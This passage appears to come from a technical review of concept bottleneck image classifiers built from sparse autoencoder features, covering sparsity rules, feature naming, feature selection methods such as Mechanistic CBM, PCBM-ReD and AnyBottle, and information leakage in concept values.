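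### Other ways to keep features off

As in SpLiCE, the penalty in the basic loss sets weak activations to zero and lowers all the others by the same amount (here $\lambda/2$, if the decoder vectors are perpendicular). Later versions avoid this distortion by changing the rule that decides which features stay active.

TopK, the rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses $k$ directly, so no penalty is needed, but every image gets the same number of features, whether it shows a blank wall or a street market. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lets the number vary between images by keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold so that an image's features don't depend on the other images in the batch.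 JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, passes activations above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active features instead of their size.

The next table applies these rules to invented activations of four features: striped, hooves, grass and fence.

| Rule | Zebras behind a fence | Striped tie |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.3$ | 0.75, 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.05, 0, 0 |
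| TopK, $k = 2$ | 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.35, 0.5, 0.55, 0.25 | 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK has to fill its second place on the tie, so it reports faint hooves.

Matryoshka versions, named after the nested Russian dolls, add up reconstruction errors at several sizes. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) use one of two such designs, which nests the dictionary itself. The first 65 or so of their 8,192 features must reconstruct the embedding as well as they can alone, as must roughly the first 310, and so on up to the full set. The early features have to stay general because they must work without the more specialised ones. In a language-model test that Shi and colleagues report, this design cut a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two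 percentage points.

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) instead uses a nested series of limits on the number of active features. It reconstructs each CLIP embedding from its 64 largest activations, then from 128, and so on, doubling up to all 6,144, and drops the limit after training. One of the paper's models left only 0.7% of the variance in ImageNet embeddings unexplained, with 83% of activations at zero. About 1,050 features are still active per image, more than the 768 coordinates of the original embedding. The code is sparse by the standards of this literature, but a person could read it only if the classifier head ignored most of the features.

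### Discover, then name, then classify

Rao and colleagues built DN-CBM, the first full pipeline from a sparse autoencoder to an interpretable classifier. They ran the images from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, through CLIP's image encoder. The autoencoder, a basic one with ReLU and a penalty on the activations, learned from the resulting embeddings without using the captions.

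They tried dictionaries two, four and eight times as wide as the embedding, with five penalty strengths. For their main encoder, they picked the combination whose reconstructions CLIP classified most accurately on ImageNet without training examples. That was the widest dictionary with the weakest penalty. This isn't surprising, because the criterion favors keeping information and doesn't measure whether people can read the features.

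To name the features, they embedded the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder $T$ and gave each feature the word closest to its decoder vector:

$$\text{name}(j) = \arg\max_{v}\ \cos\big(d_j,\, T(v)\big).$$

The paper prints "arg min", which would pick the worst-fitting word, but its text describes picking the word with the highest similarity. Wittenmayer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original, write "arg max". If feature $j$ alone is active, the reconstruction is a multiple of $d_j$, so the rule amounts to using CLIP to choose a one-word caption for an image containing only that feature. The autoencoder was trained only on images, and Rao and colleagues were surprised that its decoder vectors aligned with words at all. The names they show include "turquoise", "striped", "fog" and "asleep". The top images for the "asleep" feature contain sleeping animals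 of several species.

The third step is to freeze the encoder and the named features and fit a linear head for each new dataset, again with a penalty on the weights. Rao and colleagues did this for ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the scene dataset Places365, with accuracy close to that of a linear probe. They chose the penalty strength by validation accuracy from options that included zero, so the procedure does not guarantee that only a few weights will be nonzero.

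For one photograph of a ball pit, the largest contributions came from "fence" (0.09), "colourful" (0.09) and "spheres" (0.06). For two photographs of junkyards, "corrosion" contributed most, followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other, which matched what was in each picture. In another case, "toaster" counted towards the junkyard class. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the corroded surface, which a reader who saw only the word would be unlikely to guess.

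### The vocabulary decides the name

Features are named last, so changing the vocabulary changes the explanation but not the activations, weights or predictions. To test how much a name depends on the words available, Rao and colleagues took pairs of features that had the same name but responded to visibly different images, and renamed them after adding words to the vocabulary or removing words from it.

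| Original name | After adding finer phrases | After removing the original name |
|---|---|---|
| bridge | arch bridge | prague |
| bridge | suspension bridge | lisbon |
| tree | christmas tree | ornaments |
| tree | tree in field | branches |

The dictionary had already separated the two kinds of bridge, but the vocabulary gave them the same name. *Discover-then-name* (Mahajan, 2026) suggests that practitioners can control how specific the names are through their choice of vocabulary. The substitute names in the last column could mislead readers. Prague has a famous arch bridge and Lisbon a famous suspension bridge, so both names make sense to someone who knows that closer words were missing from the vocabulary. Someone who sees only "prague" in an explanation would conclude that the classifier had recognised a city. The naming rule doesn't flag poor matches, because it always returns the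 closest word, however far away it is.

A cut-off on the similarity would catch some of these cases, but the raw number is hard to interpret. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the best matches had similarities of about 0.15 to 0.2 when they subtracted the autoencoder's constant from the word embeddings, and above 0.42 when they didn't. Over 95% of words kept the same best-matching feature either way, so the ranking is more reliable than the similarity value.

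They then counted the features that passed three strict checks: a similarity above 0.42, a best word at least twice as similar as the runner-up, and no more than one word per feature. Of the 6,144 features in the Matryoshka model described above, 140 passed. More are probably meaningful, because the vocabulary contains near-duplicates such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", and a clear feature for blue would fail the second check. The comparison between models is more informative, since all of them were matched against the same vocabulary. Among basic autoencoders of this width, 8 features passed with the weakest penalty and 97 with a penalty thirty times as strong. TopK models that kept 32 or 64 features had over 200 that passed. So although the loss has no term for meaning, sparser training seems to produce more features that match a single word.

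Some features need a different naming rule. In a Matryoshka dictionary, a late feature may hold only what distinguishes a leatherback turtle from turtles in general, and that difference alone resembles no word. Wittenmayer and colleagues report that the nearest-word rule works for their first, general group of features but fails for the finer ones. To name a finer feature, they look for "parent" features that are nearly always active when it is, add the parents' decoder vectors and the decoder's constant to the finer feature's decoder vector, and name the sum.

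A multimodal language model judged whether each method's ten strongest concepts were present in photographs. CFM's names scored 42.8 percentage points higher than names drawn at random from its own list, compared with 20.4 for DN-CBM. The difference between the methods can't be attributed entirely to the naming rule, because CFM also works on small patches of the image and uses a larger vocabulary.

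### What the reversed order gains and loses

Label-free CBM needs a new list of phrases and a new concept layer for each set of classes. With a sparse autoencoder, adding a dataset only requires fitting one linear head. Sharing one autoencoder across datasets reduces accuracy only slightly, since Rao and colleagues gained at most 1.7 percentage points by choosing a different one for each dataset. SpLiCE can also be reused across datasets because its vocabulary is fixed.

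The more distinctive advantage is that every active feature reflects something in the encoder's embeddings. A word list like LaBo's can include phrases that CLIP fails to detect, which makes them useless as inputs. A learned feature avoids this problem because it is defined by a calculation on the embedding. It may still respond to a mixture that no one would call a concept, or be labeled with a word like "lisbon" when it responds to something else.

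Errors in the encoder also carry over to the features. In one example from Rao and colleagues, the feature named "plane" was active on a picture of an airport terminal, presumably because CLIP has learned to associate planes with terminals. The feature reflects what CLIP detects, which isn't quite the presence of a plane.

However, the researcher can't choose which concepts the autoencoder finds. Koh and colleagues could decide that a bird classifier should use belly colour and then pay people to label it. Rao and colleagues found no features as fine as bird body parts in their dictionary, and attribute this to the size and content of CC3M. Their classifier for land and water birds instead relied on whole-bird features such as "sparrow" and "gull", along with "forest" and an input named "clic". They propose training on far more images, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of features.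 This would make a missing concept less likely, but researchers still couldn't request a specific one. A radiologist who wants bone spurs as an input can only retrain on other images or with a larger dictionary, then check whether the feature appears.

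## How are discovered features filtered, relabelled and selected for a task?

A sparse autoencoder typically learns thousands of features. Most are irrelevant to any given task, and some have misleading names. DN-CBM passes them all to the linear head and relies on a penalty on the weights to limit the influence of the useless ones. Later methods shorten the list first and differ mainly in the input they give the head. Some use the feature's activation and keep the name only as a description, while others discard the activation and compute a new value from the name.

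A wrong name makes an original feature misleading, but it can make a concept relearned from that name useless. In Rao and colleagues' vocabulary test, for example, a feature that responds to suspension bridges was named "lisbon". If the classification head takes this feature as input, the classifier can still use suspension bridges, but its explanations refer to a city. If the head instead takes input from a new layer trained to recognise Lisbon, the name fits the input better, but the classifier may no longer detect suspension bridges.

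### Mechanistic CBM: learning the names again

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that a feature's name is only a hypothesis about what the feature does, and that it is hard to check. Their method, Mechanistic CBM, therefore uses the autoencoder to choose which concepts to learn, then trains a new layer to predict them. The encoder can be any trained image classifier. For ImageNet, they used an ordinary ResNet-50 and learned 8,192 features from its 2,048-dimensional embeddings, with about 39 features active per image.

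The first step is to prune features that hardly ever activate. Let $L(z)$ be the network's classification error with the embedding $z$, and let $\hat z$ be the reconstruction of $z$ from the remaining features. The recovered loss is

$$1-\frac{L(\hat z)-L(z)}{L(0)-L(z)}.$$

The recovered loss equals 1 if the reconstruction works as well as the original embedding and 0 if it works no better than a vector of zeros. If the error were 1.0 with the original, 7.0 with zeros and 1.3 with the reconstruction, the recovered loss would be $1 - 0.3/6 = 0.95$. De Santis and colleagues drop every feature that activates on fewer training images than a cutoff, which they choose so that the recovered loss falls by no more than about 1%. On ImageNet it fell only from 97.74% to 97.63%. But the recovered loss is an average over all images, so dropping a feature that matters a great deal for a handful of them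 would barely change it.

Next, the multimodal model GPT-4.1 names each remaining feature. It receives the ten images that activate the feature most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten images that don't activate it. Five of those ten are random, and the other five are the ones most similar to the activating images. The similar images help most in narrowing down the name. If all the activating images show zebras and the others show cars and soup, "stripes" and "hooves" fit equally well, but a horse that leaves the feature inactive rules out "hooves". GPT-4.1 is not allowed to answer with a class name, and the researchers ask again if it does. The highlighting can cause errors. Some features of a skin-lesion classifier got names about skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighted skin around a mole.

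De Santis and colleagues then merge features with nearly identical names. They embed the names with a language model and combine any two whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.98. This leaves 2,648 concepts for ImageNet and 278 for the 200 bird species.

GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not. Up to 500 of them activate the original feature, drawn from the top 5% of its activations, or from the 500 strongest if the top 5% contains fewer. An equal number don't activate it, and half of those are again look-alikes. Both sets are spread across the classes so that the concept doesn't become a stand-in for one class, a safeguard that PS-CBM's labels lack. GPT-4.1 receives 25 images at a time in a grid, along with a second grid of the feature's 25 strongest images for reference.

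Labelling every concept on all 1.28 million training images would take about 3.4 billion judgements, and this procedure needs about 2.6 million. Most image–concept pairs therefore have no label, and the training loss has to skip them. Let $\Omega$ be the set of labelled pairs, $y_{ik}$ the label of concept $k$ on image $i$, and $\hat y_{ik}$ the predicted probability. The new concept layer minimises

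$$\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(i,k)\in\Omega}\mathrm{BCE}(\hat y_{ik},\,y_{ik}),$$

where BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which is $-\log \hat y$ for a concept labelled present and $-\log(1-\hat y)$ for one labelled absent. Suppose the layer gives an image 0.9 for "striped" (labelled present), 0.2 for "fence" (labelled absent) and 0.6 for "hooves" (unlabelled). The loss is the average of 0.105 and 0.223, or 0.164, and the guess about hooves has no effect. The actual loss also gives more weight to the rarer label of each concept.

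The last step is to train the usual sparse linear head on the new concept values. In the ImageNet model, modems and radios share concepts about ports and antennas, and the head separates them mainly by concepts about indicator lights and control knobs.

### What the labels cost and how good they are

Naming costs $0.02 per concept and labelling $0.14, so the 2,648 ImageNet concepts cost about $53 to name and $371 to label, or $424 in total. The total is slightly higher if GPT-4.1 also named the features that were later merged. Koh and colleagues' bird concepts required 3.7 million crowdworker judgements, which is of the same order as the 2.6 million here, so money is no longer much of an obstacle. Labelling images one at a time instead of in grids would cost 25 times as much, about $9,250.

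It would also produce better labels. De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label 293 of the bird attributes on 25 photographs each and compared the answers with those of the crowdworkers:

| What GPT-4.1 saw | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Grid of 25 images, concept name only | 65.91% |
| Grid of 25 images, name and reference images | 69.46% |
| One image at a time, name and reference images | 74.00% |

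The crowdworkers' labels are noisy, so these numbers probably understate GPT-4.1's accuracy. Still, the method uses the grid, and a concept layer trained on such labels starts with many wrong examples.

The researchers also tested whether the reference images could introduce a second concept. They replaced five of the 25 reference images with images of an unrelated attribute and added one such image to each batch. GPT-4.1 wrongly marked 23.2% of the added images as showing the target concept, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negatives. The researchers conclude that the name guides the labelling and the contamination hardly matters. But the comparison included only 293 added images, too few to rule out an increase of several percentage points.

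If the name does guide the labels, the relearned concept can differ from the original feature. That is acceptable if the goal is an input that matches its name, but it makes the quality of the naming model critical. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the open model InternVL3.5 made the names more generic, caused more of them to be merged, and shrank the ImageNet list from 2,648 concepts to 1,768. With about five concepts accounting for 95% of each class score, accuracy fell from 72.18% to 56.76%.

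Judging by its number of parameters, the new layer computes each concept value as a weighted sum of the 2,048 embedding coordinates, as the autoencoder's encoder does before setting negative results to zero. Relearning therefore mainly changes the training objective, from reconstructing the embedding to reproducing GPT-4.1's labels. On held-out ImageNet images labelled the same way, the layer ranked a positive image above a negative one 88.9% of the time. It has evidently learned most of what GPT-4.1 labels, though possibly through cues that merely accompany the concept. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that concept prediction remains a black box.

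Explanations also look different without the step that sets negative values to zero. An inactive native feature adds nothing to any class, but a relearned concept almost never has a value of exactly zero. Each relearned concept with a non-zero weight therefore contributes on almost every image, and explanations contain entries such as "NOT scattered light brown pigmentation".

It is hard to say whether relearning is better overall. Mechanistic CBM is more accurate than DN-CBM with the same number of contributing concepts, but the two also use different encoders and dictionaries. A fair test would change only the concept layer.

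### PCBM-ReD: keeping only the texts

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also keep the names and discard the activations, but they don't label images or train a concept layer. Their method, PCBM-ReD, uses an autoencoder to find what CLIP distinguishes in a dataset. For each feature, a multimodal model describes the 20 images with the highest activations. A language model, given only the descriptions, proposes ten concepts they might share. It then scores the concepts from 1 to 10, with instructions to favour visible properties that separate the classes and to avoid shortcuts such as the background. The method keeps only concepts that score above 6.

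One feature can therefore produce several phrases or none. The naming step uses no contrasting images, unlike in Mechanistic CBM, and no later step tests whether a phrase applies to the images that activate the feature.

PCBM-ReD then builds its list one phrase at a time, adding whichever phrase's CLIP text embedding most improves the reconstruction of the training images from the phrases chosen so far. It skips any phrase whose embedding is already a weighted sum of the chosen phrases' embeddings.

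To get concept values for an image, Gong and colleagues write its embedding as a weighted sum of the phrase embeddings, as SpLiCE does with common words. They use orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects the phrase most closely aligned with the embedding, subtracts that phrase's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. It refits all the weights after each addition and stops when it reaches the number of phrases set by the researcher.

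For example, the invented zebra photograph used to explain SpLiCE had the embedding $(0.5, 0.7, 0.1, 0.5)$, and the vocabulary had "striped" at $(1,0,0,0)$, "horse" at $(0,1,0,0)$, "grass" at $(0,0,1,0)$ and "zebra" at $(0.6,0.8,0,0)$.

| Phrases allowed | Decomposition |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 zebra |
| 2 | 0.86 zebra + 0.1 grass |
| 3 | 0.875 zebra + 0.1 grass − 0.025 striped |

Unlike SpLiCE, standard orthogonal matching pursuit allows negative weights. With three phrases, for example, a photograph of a zebra gets a negative weight for "striped". The weight corrects a small error left by "zebra", but it is useless as a description. These corrections become more common as more phrases are added.

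Readability therefore depends heavily on the number of phrases. The main text describes a decomposition into "only a few key concepts", but in the appendix the search for the number of phrases starts at 650 and goes up to the full list. The CLIP embeddings have 768 coordinates, so there can be at most 768 phrases that are not weighted sums of one another. Each image then uses at least about 85% of the longest possible list. The search picks the number by reconstruction error, which can only fall as phrases are added.

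With 768 independent phrases, the reconstruction would be exact, and the classifier would be an ordinary linear probe written in different coordinates. At 650 it is probably close to that. This would explain why PCBM-ReD preserves CLIP's behaviour so well. For instance, its ImageNet accuracy without training examples is 72.89%, compared with 72.90% for CLIP. The head doesn't shorten the explanation either. Gong and colleagues fit a vector for each class, and a phrase's weight for that class is the dot product of this vector with the phrase's embedding. These weights are hardly ever zero, so a complete explanation of one class score has at least 650 terms, some positive and some negative.

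In the user study, 39 volunteers rated explanations made up of the top concepts and preferred PCBM-ReD's to LaBo's on most datasets. This is evidence that the phrases describe visible things, but not much evidence that a reader who sees a few of 650 terms understands the decision. Some of the top phrases are also odd, such as "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes" for a correctly classified Tibetan terrier.

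Shorter lists of phrases seem feasible. Averaged over two datasets of tiny photographs and one of bird species, accuracy was already reasonable with 50 phrases and nearly levelled off at 300. The versions with shorter lists would be more interesting as interpretable classifiers than the most accurate ones.

### AnyBottle: keeping the features but selecting few

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses the features' activations directly as inputs to the classifier head and focuses on finding a small set of features. Its autoencoder has 8,192 features and is applied to the embeddings of small image patches, so it shows where in the image a feature is active. A feature's value for the whole image is its highest activation on any patch.

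A black-box "teacher" guides the selection. It is a small non-linear network that predicts the class from the same frozen encoder's embeddings. The selected features should allow a linear "student" to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Let $Y$ contain the teacher's outputs for all training images, one row per image and one column per class. Let $C_S$ contain the activations of the features selected so far, plus a column of ones. Each round fits $Y$ from $C_S$ by least squares and computes the residual

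$$R = Y - C_S\hat W,$$

where $\hat W$ holds the fitted coefficients. A row of $R$ with large entries belongs to an image on which the selected features can't account for the teacher's answer.

AnyBottle takes the 200 images with the largest residuals and compares which patches influence the teacher's and the student's predictions. It estimates each patch's influence on the teacher from gradients, which measure how much the correct class's score would change with the patch. The student's feature contributions can be computed exactly by multiplying each feature's weight by its activation, and each contribution is assigned to the patch where the feature peaks. Patches that influence the teacher but not the student are called "blind spots". A feature becomes a candidate only if it is strongly active in the blind spots of at least three images, and the 30 most promising candidates go on to the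 next step.

Each candidate $j$, with activations $c_j$ over all training images, then gets the score

$$s_j = \frac{\|c_j^\top R\|_2}{\|c_j\|_2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The feature with the highest score joins the set. The table below shows the calculation for invented numbers, with a single column of $R$ for the class "chainsaw".

| | Chainsaw 1 | Chainsaw 2 | Golf ball | Church | Score |
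|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Toothed chain | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Red handle | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Daylight | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

"Red handle" has the largest activation, but dividing by $\|c_j\|_2$ removes that advantage, and "toothed chain" scores highest because it explains both chainsaws. "Daylight" scores zero because the column of ones already accounts for anything constant across images. A near-copy of a feature already in the set would also score close to zero, since a least-squares residual is perpendicular to everything used in the fit. This helps avoid selecting the duplicates that large dictionaries contain.

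After each addition, the student trains again and the next round begins. Selection stops when the student's validation accuracy comes within 0.1 percentage points of the teacher's, no candidate scores high enough, progress stalls, or the maximum number of rounds is reached. Stammer and colleagues then keep the feature set with the best validation accuracy. In a run on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, round 11 added a feature for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

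The order of selection also allows shorter explanations for easy images. In the final training, a procedure called nested dropout picks a random length $l$ at each step, sets every feature after the $l$-th to zero, and trains the head to classify from the rest. The head therefore learns to classify with the first two features, the first sixteen, or all of them. On a new image, it can add features in order and stop as soon as its confidence passes a threshold, though a confident early answer can be wrong. The head reached 90% confidence after two active features for an image of a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, and 95% after 14 for a polar bear. These counts exclude features that were inactive on the image.

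### How much the selection contributes

In an ablation, Stammer and colleagues removed parts of the selection one after another. The full method selected an average of 145 features across six image datasets. This rose to 166 without the prefiltering of candidates, to 191 when they also removed the restriction to blind spots, and to 231 when they also picked features at random instead of by score. The features also became less coherent at each step, with a measure of the similarity of the patches that most activate a feature falling from 0.362 to 0.272 overall.

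The average accuracy relative to the teacher fell as well, from −0.4 to −2.1 percentage points, but the results for the individual datasets put this in a different light:

| Dataset | Features, full method | Features, random | Gap to teacher, full method | Gap to teacher, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 34 | 185 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | 129 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| 15 machines | 110 | 265 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
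| 20 animals and machines | 76 | 150 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | 231 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| 7 skin lesions | 447 | 428 | −2.2 | −11.7 |

Almost all of the difference in average accuracy comes from the skin lesion dataset. On the other five datasets, the average gap is about −0.1 points with either method, while random selection uses more than twice as many features (192 compared with 85). A few hundred random features apparently contain enough information for most of these tasks. Careful selection makes the list shorter and its entries more coherent, which is what a reader needs, but high accuracy alone is not evidence that the selected features are the right ones.

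The table counts all features in the classifier, not just those used in one decision. The counts also depend on fine-tuning. Before selecting features, Stammer and colleagues fine-tune the autoencoder on each dataset so that the teacher's outputs are similar for original and reconstructed embeddings. This cut the number of features from 81 to 34 on Imagenette and from 404 to 166 on flowers, but raised it from 58 to 76 on the mixed animals and machines. Fine-tuning makes the method less convenient than DN-CBM, because each new dataset needs its own version of the dictionary as well as a new head.

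More intensive naming methods become practical once the list of features is short. An automated agent can look at the images that activate a feature most strongly, generate or edit new ones, and check whether the feature still activates after a change such as a different colour. Running up to 25 rounds of these experiments per feature is feasible for 34 features but not for 8,192. The agent still makes mistakes, and it named one Imagenette feature after a fuel nozzle although several of the feature's images more plausibly show a chainsaw handle. This error affects the explanation but not the prediction, because the classifier head uses the feature's activation and not its name.

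The teacher limits what the selection can find. If the teacher recognises boats by the water around them, the selection will include a water feature because it reduces the residual. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a person can spot such shortcuts more easily among a few dozen features than among thousands. That seems right as long as the feature is labelled "water".

### Choosing features for each image

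The classifier in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, by Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), produces short explanations in a different way. According to Stammer and colleagues, the method cuts each class's training images into crops, runs them through a frozen ResNet-50, and factorises the resulting activations into a small number of directions. This non-negative matrix factorisation approximates each crop's activations as a weighted sum of the directions, with no negative weights or entries. Because the terms cannot cancel each other out, the directions tend to represent parts that add up.

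A concept's value is the cosine similarity between an image and the concept's direction. A gate switches off concepts with low similarity to that image, and a sparse linear head classifies the image from the rest. Unlike the learned switches in Panousis and colleagues' classifier, this gate depends on the concept's similarity to the image, so it leaves a concept out of an explanation because the image matches it poorly. The dictionary is fitted to one task from the start, because the number of directions grows with the number of classes and the crops come from known classes.

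### Training the dictionary on the classes

ClasSAE takes this further by using the class labels to train the autoencoder itself. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, add a matrix $M$ in which the entry $M_{ic}$, between 0 and 1, says how strongly feature $i$ claims class $c$. Claims are limited to an average of 40 classes per feature, but the training can distribute them unevenly. A specialised feature may claim one class and a general one a hundred. The score of a class is roughly the share of the image's active features that claim it:

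$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{k(x)}\sum_i p_i(x)\,M_{ic},$$

where $k(x)$ is the number of active features and $p_i(x)$ is close to 1 if feature $i$ is among them and close to 0 otherwise. If an image has four active features and three of them claim "zebra" while two claim "horse", the scores are 0.75 and 0.5. How strongly the features are active makes no difference. Training rewards a high score for the correct class relative to the others, in addition to good reconstruction. It adjusts both the claims and the features, so features shift towards patterns that separate the classes.

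The class with the highest score is the prediction, so no separate head is necessary. On ImageNet with CLIP embeddings, the three versions of ClasSAE reached between 75.0% and 79.9% accuracy. An ordinary autoencoder reached 76.0% with a matrix that Stępień and colleagues computed after training from how often each feature occurs with each class. Training on the labels raised accuracy by at most four points and made the reconstructions worse.

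Each vote in this classifier is easy to understand, but there are too many of them. About 380 of the 16,384 features are active on an image, and the limit on claims works out to an average of about 655 features per class. The explanations may also be circular, because a feature trained to respond only to zebras is a good classifier input but a poor explanation, much like the class names that Label-free CBM filters out. Class-specific features are an advantage for the main goal of Stępień and colleagues, which is to edit or remove particular classes from a model's embeddings.

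### A tree instead of a weighted sum

Once the inputs have names, the head doesn't have to be linear. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a decision tree with a sparse linear head for a robot that views a kitchen scene and chooses its next action, such as opening a microwave. The concepts came from a language model rather than a learned dictionary, and the researchers checked the list by hand. To compute the concept values, a multimodal model labels the images and a linear layer on a frozen encoder learns to reproduce the labels, much as in Mechanistic CBM. Training also uses a loss for predicting the correct action, so the values may shift towards whatever helps that prediction, as in Koh and colleagues' joint training.

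Both heads take the same concept values as input. The tree makes up to seven comparisons, each between one value and a threshold. The table shows how much of a task the robot's choices covered before the first wrong one, when the heads also received the concept values from the previous step.

| Task | Sparse linear head | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 100.0% | 94.9% |
| Heating bread | 79.7% | 84.6% |
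| Preparing iced cola | 87.3% | 95.1% |
| Brewing coffee | 18.2% | 37.1% |

The tree did better on the three harder tasks, although its coffee results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points. It may have done better because the right action depends on combinations of features. When bread is inside the microwave, for example, the right action is to close the door if it is open, but something else if it is already closed. A linear head gives "bread inside microwave" the same weight in both situations, while a tree can branch differently in each. Object classes may depend less on such combinations, so the tree may not have the same advantage on ImageNet.

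Label quality affected both accuracy and the size of the explanations. When Wen and colleagues trained the concept layer on CLIP similarities instead of the multimodal model's answers, the trees grew larger, used more concepts and made more mistakes. With good labels, a tree limited to four levels performed well on most tasks and needed fewer than four questions on average.

Such a path is short enough to read in full, but the thresholds need checking. In one error, the bread was in the microwave, but the concept "bread inside microwave" had a value of 0.555, below the tree's learned threshold of 0.578. The tree therefore followed the branch for bread that is somewhere else and output the action of opening the door.

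## Does high accuracy show that the concepts carry the information?

The classifier's head receives only the concept values, so if it can accurately tell 200 bird species apart, the values must contain whatever distinguishes them. But the names of the concepts may have little to do with that accuracy. A concept value is a number with many decimal places, and the name accounts for only part of how that number varies between images.

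### A concept unrelated to the class can still predict it

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, give an example in which points in a plane form four clusters. Each point has a concept (absent or present) and a class (A or B). Both classes are equally common with and without the concept, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the class. A small network learns to predict the concept from a point's position and outputs a probability, called a soft value. The soft values in the table are illustrative.

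| Cluster centre | Concept | Class | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | absent | A | 0.02 |
| (1, −1) | absent | B | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | present | A | 0.88 |
| (−1, 2) | present | B | 0.98 |

The concept depends only on whether a point lies above or below the horizontal axis, but the network's confidence increases with distance from the axis, and that distance separates the classes. A classifier using the three training points with the most similar soft values was 85.6% accurate. When Lockhart and colleagues rounded the values to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to 49.5%, no better than guessing. A linear head couldn't use the whole pattern, because classes A and B alternate, but a single cut between 0.02 and 0.12 would still classify three of the four clusters correctly.

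They also repeated an experiment on handwritten digits, in which the class is "odd" or "even" and the only concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4". The data contain no 3s or 4s, so both concepts are always absent. The soft values still predicted the class correctly 67.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the rounded values.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $C_j$ be the true concept, $\hat C_j$ the value the model computes for it, and $Y$ the class. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Task leakage occurs when

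$$I(\hat C_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y).$$

In the cluster example, the right side is zero. The left side must be at least 0.4 bits to allow 85.6% accuracy, and one bit would determine the class. There is also inter-concept leakage, where the value of one concept carries information about another. For example, a "striped" value might rise when there is grass in the picture, even among animals with the same stripes. In both cases, a reader who sees "striped: 1.80" in an explanation will attribute information to the stripes that came from something else.

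### Random words in place of concepts

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how much the wording of a concept list matters. They classified the 200 bird species from CLIP's similarity scores, using either attributes written by GPT-3 or phrases made of one to five random English words. The random phrases were as accurate as the attributes with 512 phrases and still close with 256. They fell far behind only when the list was short, such as 64 phrases.

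Phrases that combined random colours with "wings" did worse than random words when there were many phrases and better when there were few. Hundreds of phrases about wing colour measure nearly the same thing, but even a few measure something relevant to birds.

Yan and colleagues also took 32 of the attributes that people had chosen for the bird photographs and trained one classifier on human ratings of these attributes and another on CLIP's scores for them. The human ratings gave 9.78% accuracy and CLIP's scores 28.69%. They conclude that the human labels are noisier, which is probably part of the explanation. But CLIP's score for "striped belly" also varies with everything else that moves the image embedding toward the embedding of that phrase, and the classifier can use this extra information.

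### Why random directions are enough

Srivastava and colleagues proved a theorem that accounts for the random words. Suppose embeddings $z$ have $d$ coordinates and a linear probe computes a class score $w\cdot z + b$. Now let the concept layer consist of $k$ random directions. Its matrix $W_c$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the head receives only the $k$ numbers $W_c z$. For each random layer, take the linear head that imitates the probe best, and let $E(k)$ be its average squared error over images and random draws. Then

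$$E(k) \le \begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|_2^2, & k<d,\\[4pt] 0, & k\ge d.\end{cases}$$

Here $\|w\|_2^2$ is the squared length of the probe's weight vector, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the embeddings along the direction in which they vary most (the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix). Their product is the largest variance a score with weights of this length could have.

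The proof uses the fact that a head with weights $\tilde w$ on the concept values computes $\tilde w\cdot(W_c z) = (W_c^\top\tilde w)\cdot z$, so it acts as a probe whose weight vector is a combination of the $k$ random directions. Such a head can reproduce all of $w$ except the part outside the span of those directions. Random directions are equally likely to point any way, so their span captures on average a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. In three dimensions, for example, two random directions span a plane, which captures two thirds of the squared length on average. The part of $w$ outside the span can change the score's variance by at most $\lambda_{\max}$ times that part's squared length, which gives the bound. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the directions span the whole space and the head can reproduce $w$ exactly.

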